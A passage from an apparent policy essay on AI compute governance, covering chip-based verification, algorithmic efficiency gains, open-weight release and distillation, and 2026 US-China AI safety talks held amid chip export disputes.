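Inspectors who could examine the chips would learn much more. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, while developers keep records of how they trained each model. Inspectors would check a sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to see whether they got the same weights. This could reveal a forbidden run, but it would require chips that owners couldn't tamper with and governments willing to admit inspectors. Without that access, power readings and chip counts are better suited to enforcing a cap on the size of data centres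 than to enforcing a rule about what developers may train.

### How capability spreads without the hardware

Better algorithms let developers train equally good models with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Over three years, that would reduce the requirement by a factor of

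2^(36/8) ≈ 23

A model that needed 10^26 operations today would then need about 4.4 × 10^24, below both the California and EU thresholds. Small developers may gain less, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the past improvement depended on training at large scale.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better compute efficiency. More developers can reach a given capability, and the developers with the most compute can go further. Export controls can therefore keep a rival behind for longer than they can keep it from reaching any particular dangerous capability. Pilz and colleagues expect that the largest developers will usually discover such capabilities first, which would give governments some time to prepare.

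Regulators have to keep adjusting any threshold based on compute. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold and can also regulate a smaller model if its abilities or number of users justify it. In California, a state agency will recommend updates every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The American limit of 12 million TPP on renting chips to Chinese customers will also allow more capable models as algorithms improve, unless officials lower it.

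A model's abilities spread much faster when its developer publishes the weights. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips to train V3, then let anyone download it. V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, so the model fits in the memory of a single server with eight H200 chips. An export control on training chips doesn't stop someone from running a model that another company has already trained and released. The EU can require a developer to test a large open model before releasing it in Europe, but once people have downloaded copies, neither export controls nor rules on developers can recall them.

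Another route is distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 reasoning model, to train a model with 32 billion parameters. That model solved 72.6% of problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%. So a developer without the hardware to build a strong reasoning model can still acquire some of its ability.

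Chip controls can't stop a foreign company from collecting a model's answers over the internet to train its own. A rule that made AI companies identify their customers and look for signs of mass copying might stop this, though it wouldn't help with models whose weights are public. The foreign company's chip supply would still limit how many people its model could serve.

### Safety talks during the chip dispute

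Restricting supplies could make it harder to get a rival to cooperate on safety. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry. The two governments held no second round of talks before President Biden left office.

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed Nvidia's chips and AI safety in Beijing in May. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) quotes Trump as saying they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". The two governments held an AI dialogue shortly before their leaders' September summit in Washington, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

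At that summit they agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical, except that the Chinese version says AI and the American one says "super intelligence". The agreement is therefore better documented than China's promises on minerals at Busan, which the two governments described differently. Disputes over supplies continued during the same visit. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House was still seeking a return to "appropriate levels" of rare-earth shipments.

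Much about the channel remained undefined. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security, but Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House fact sheet didn't define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

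On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring the talks closer to what rules on developers cover, but exchanging advice about testing doesn't oblige anyone to test.

Six days later the United States issued its rule on remote access to chips. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States enforced it (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026).

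Trump and Xi still discussed safety when they met in Shenzhen three days after the rule. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as telling NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition". The Chinese account of the meeting also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

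The next day, Bessent described a more specific result. AsiaOne reports that he said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, and that competition over AI wouldn't affect this. This went further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent didn't explain how either country would check the other's compliance.

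The chip rule didn't end the safety talks. This is weak evidence that the restrictions do no harm, because the meeting came only days after the rule and the promises required little of either side. China also had other reasons to stay on good terms with Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Beijing blamed the latest controls partly on divisions within his administration, which gave it a reason to preserve its relationship with him.

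American opposition to regulation may limit cooperation as much as the chip dispute does. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice), according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

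The chip controls would probably be a greater obstacle to an agreement that required inspections. If China let foreign inspectors count the chips in its data centres, it could also give Washington evidence of smuggling, which might lead to new restrictions or prosecutions. To find out how much compute China has, Washington might have to agree beforehand that inspectors would not pass on such evidence, or that it would overlook smuggled chips already in China.
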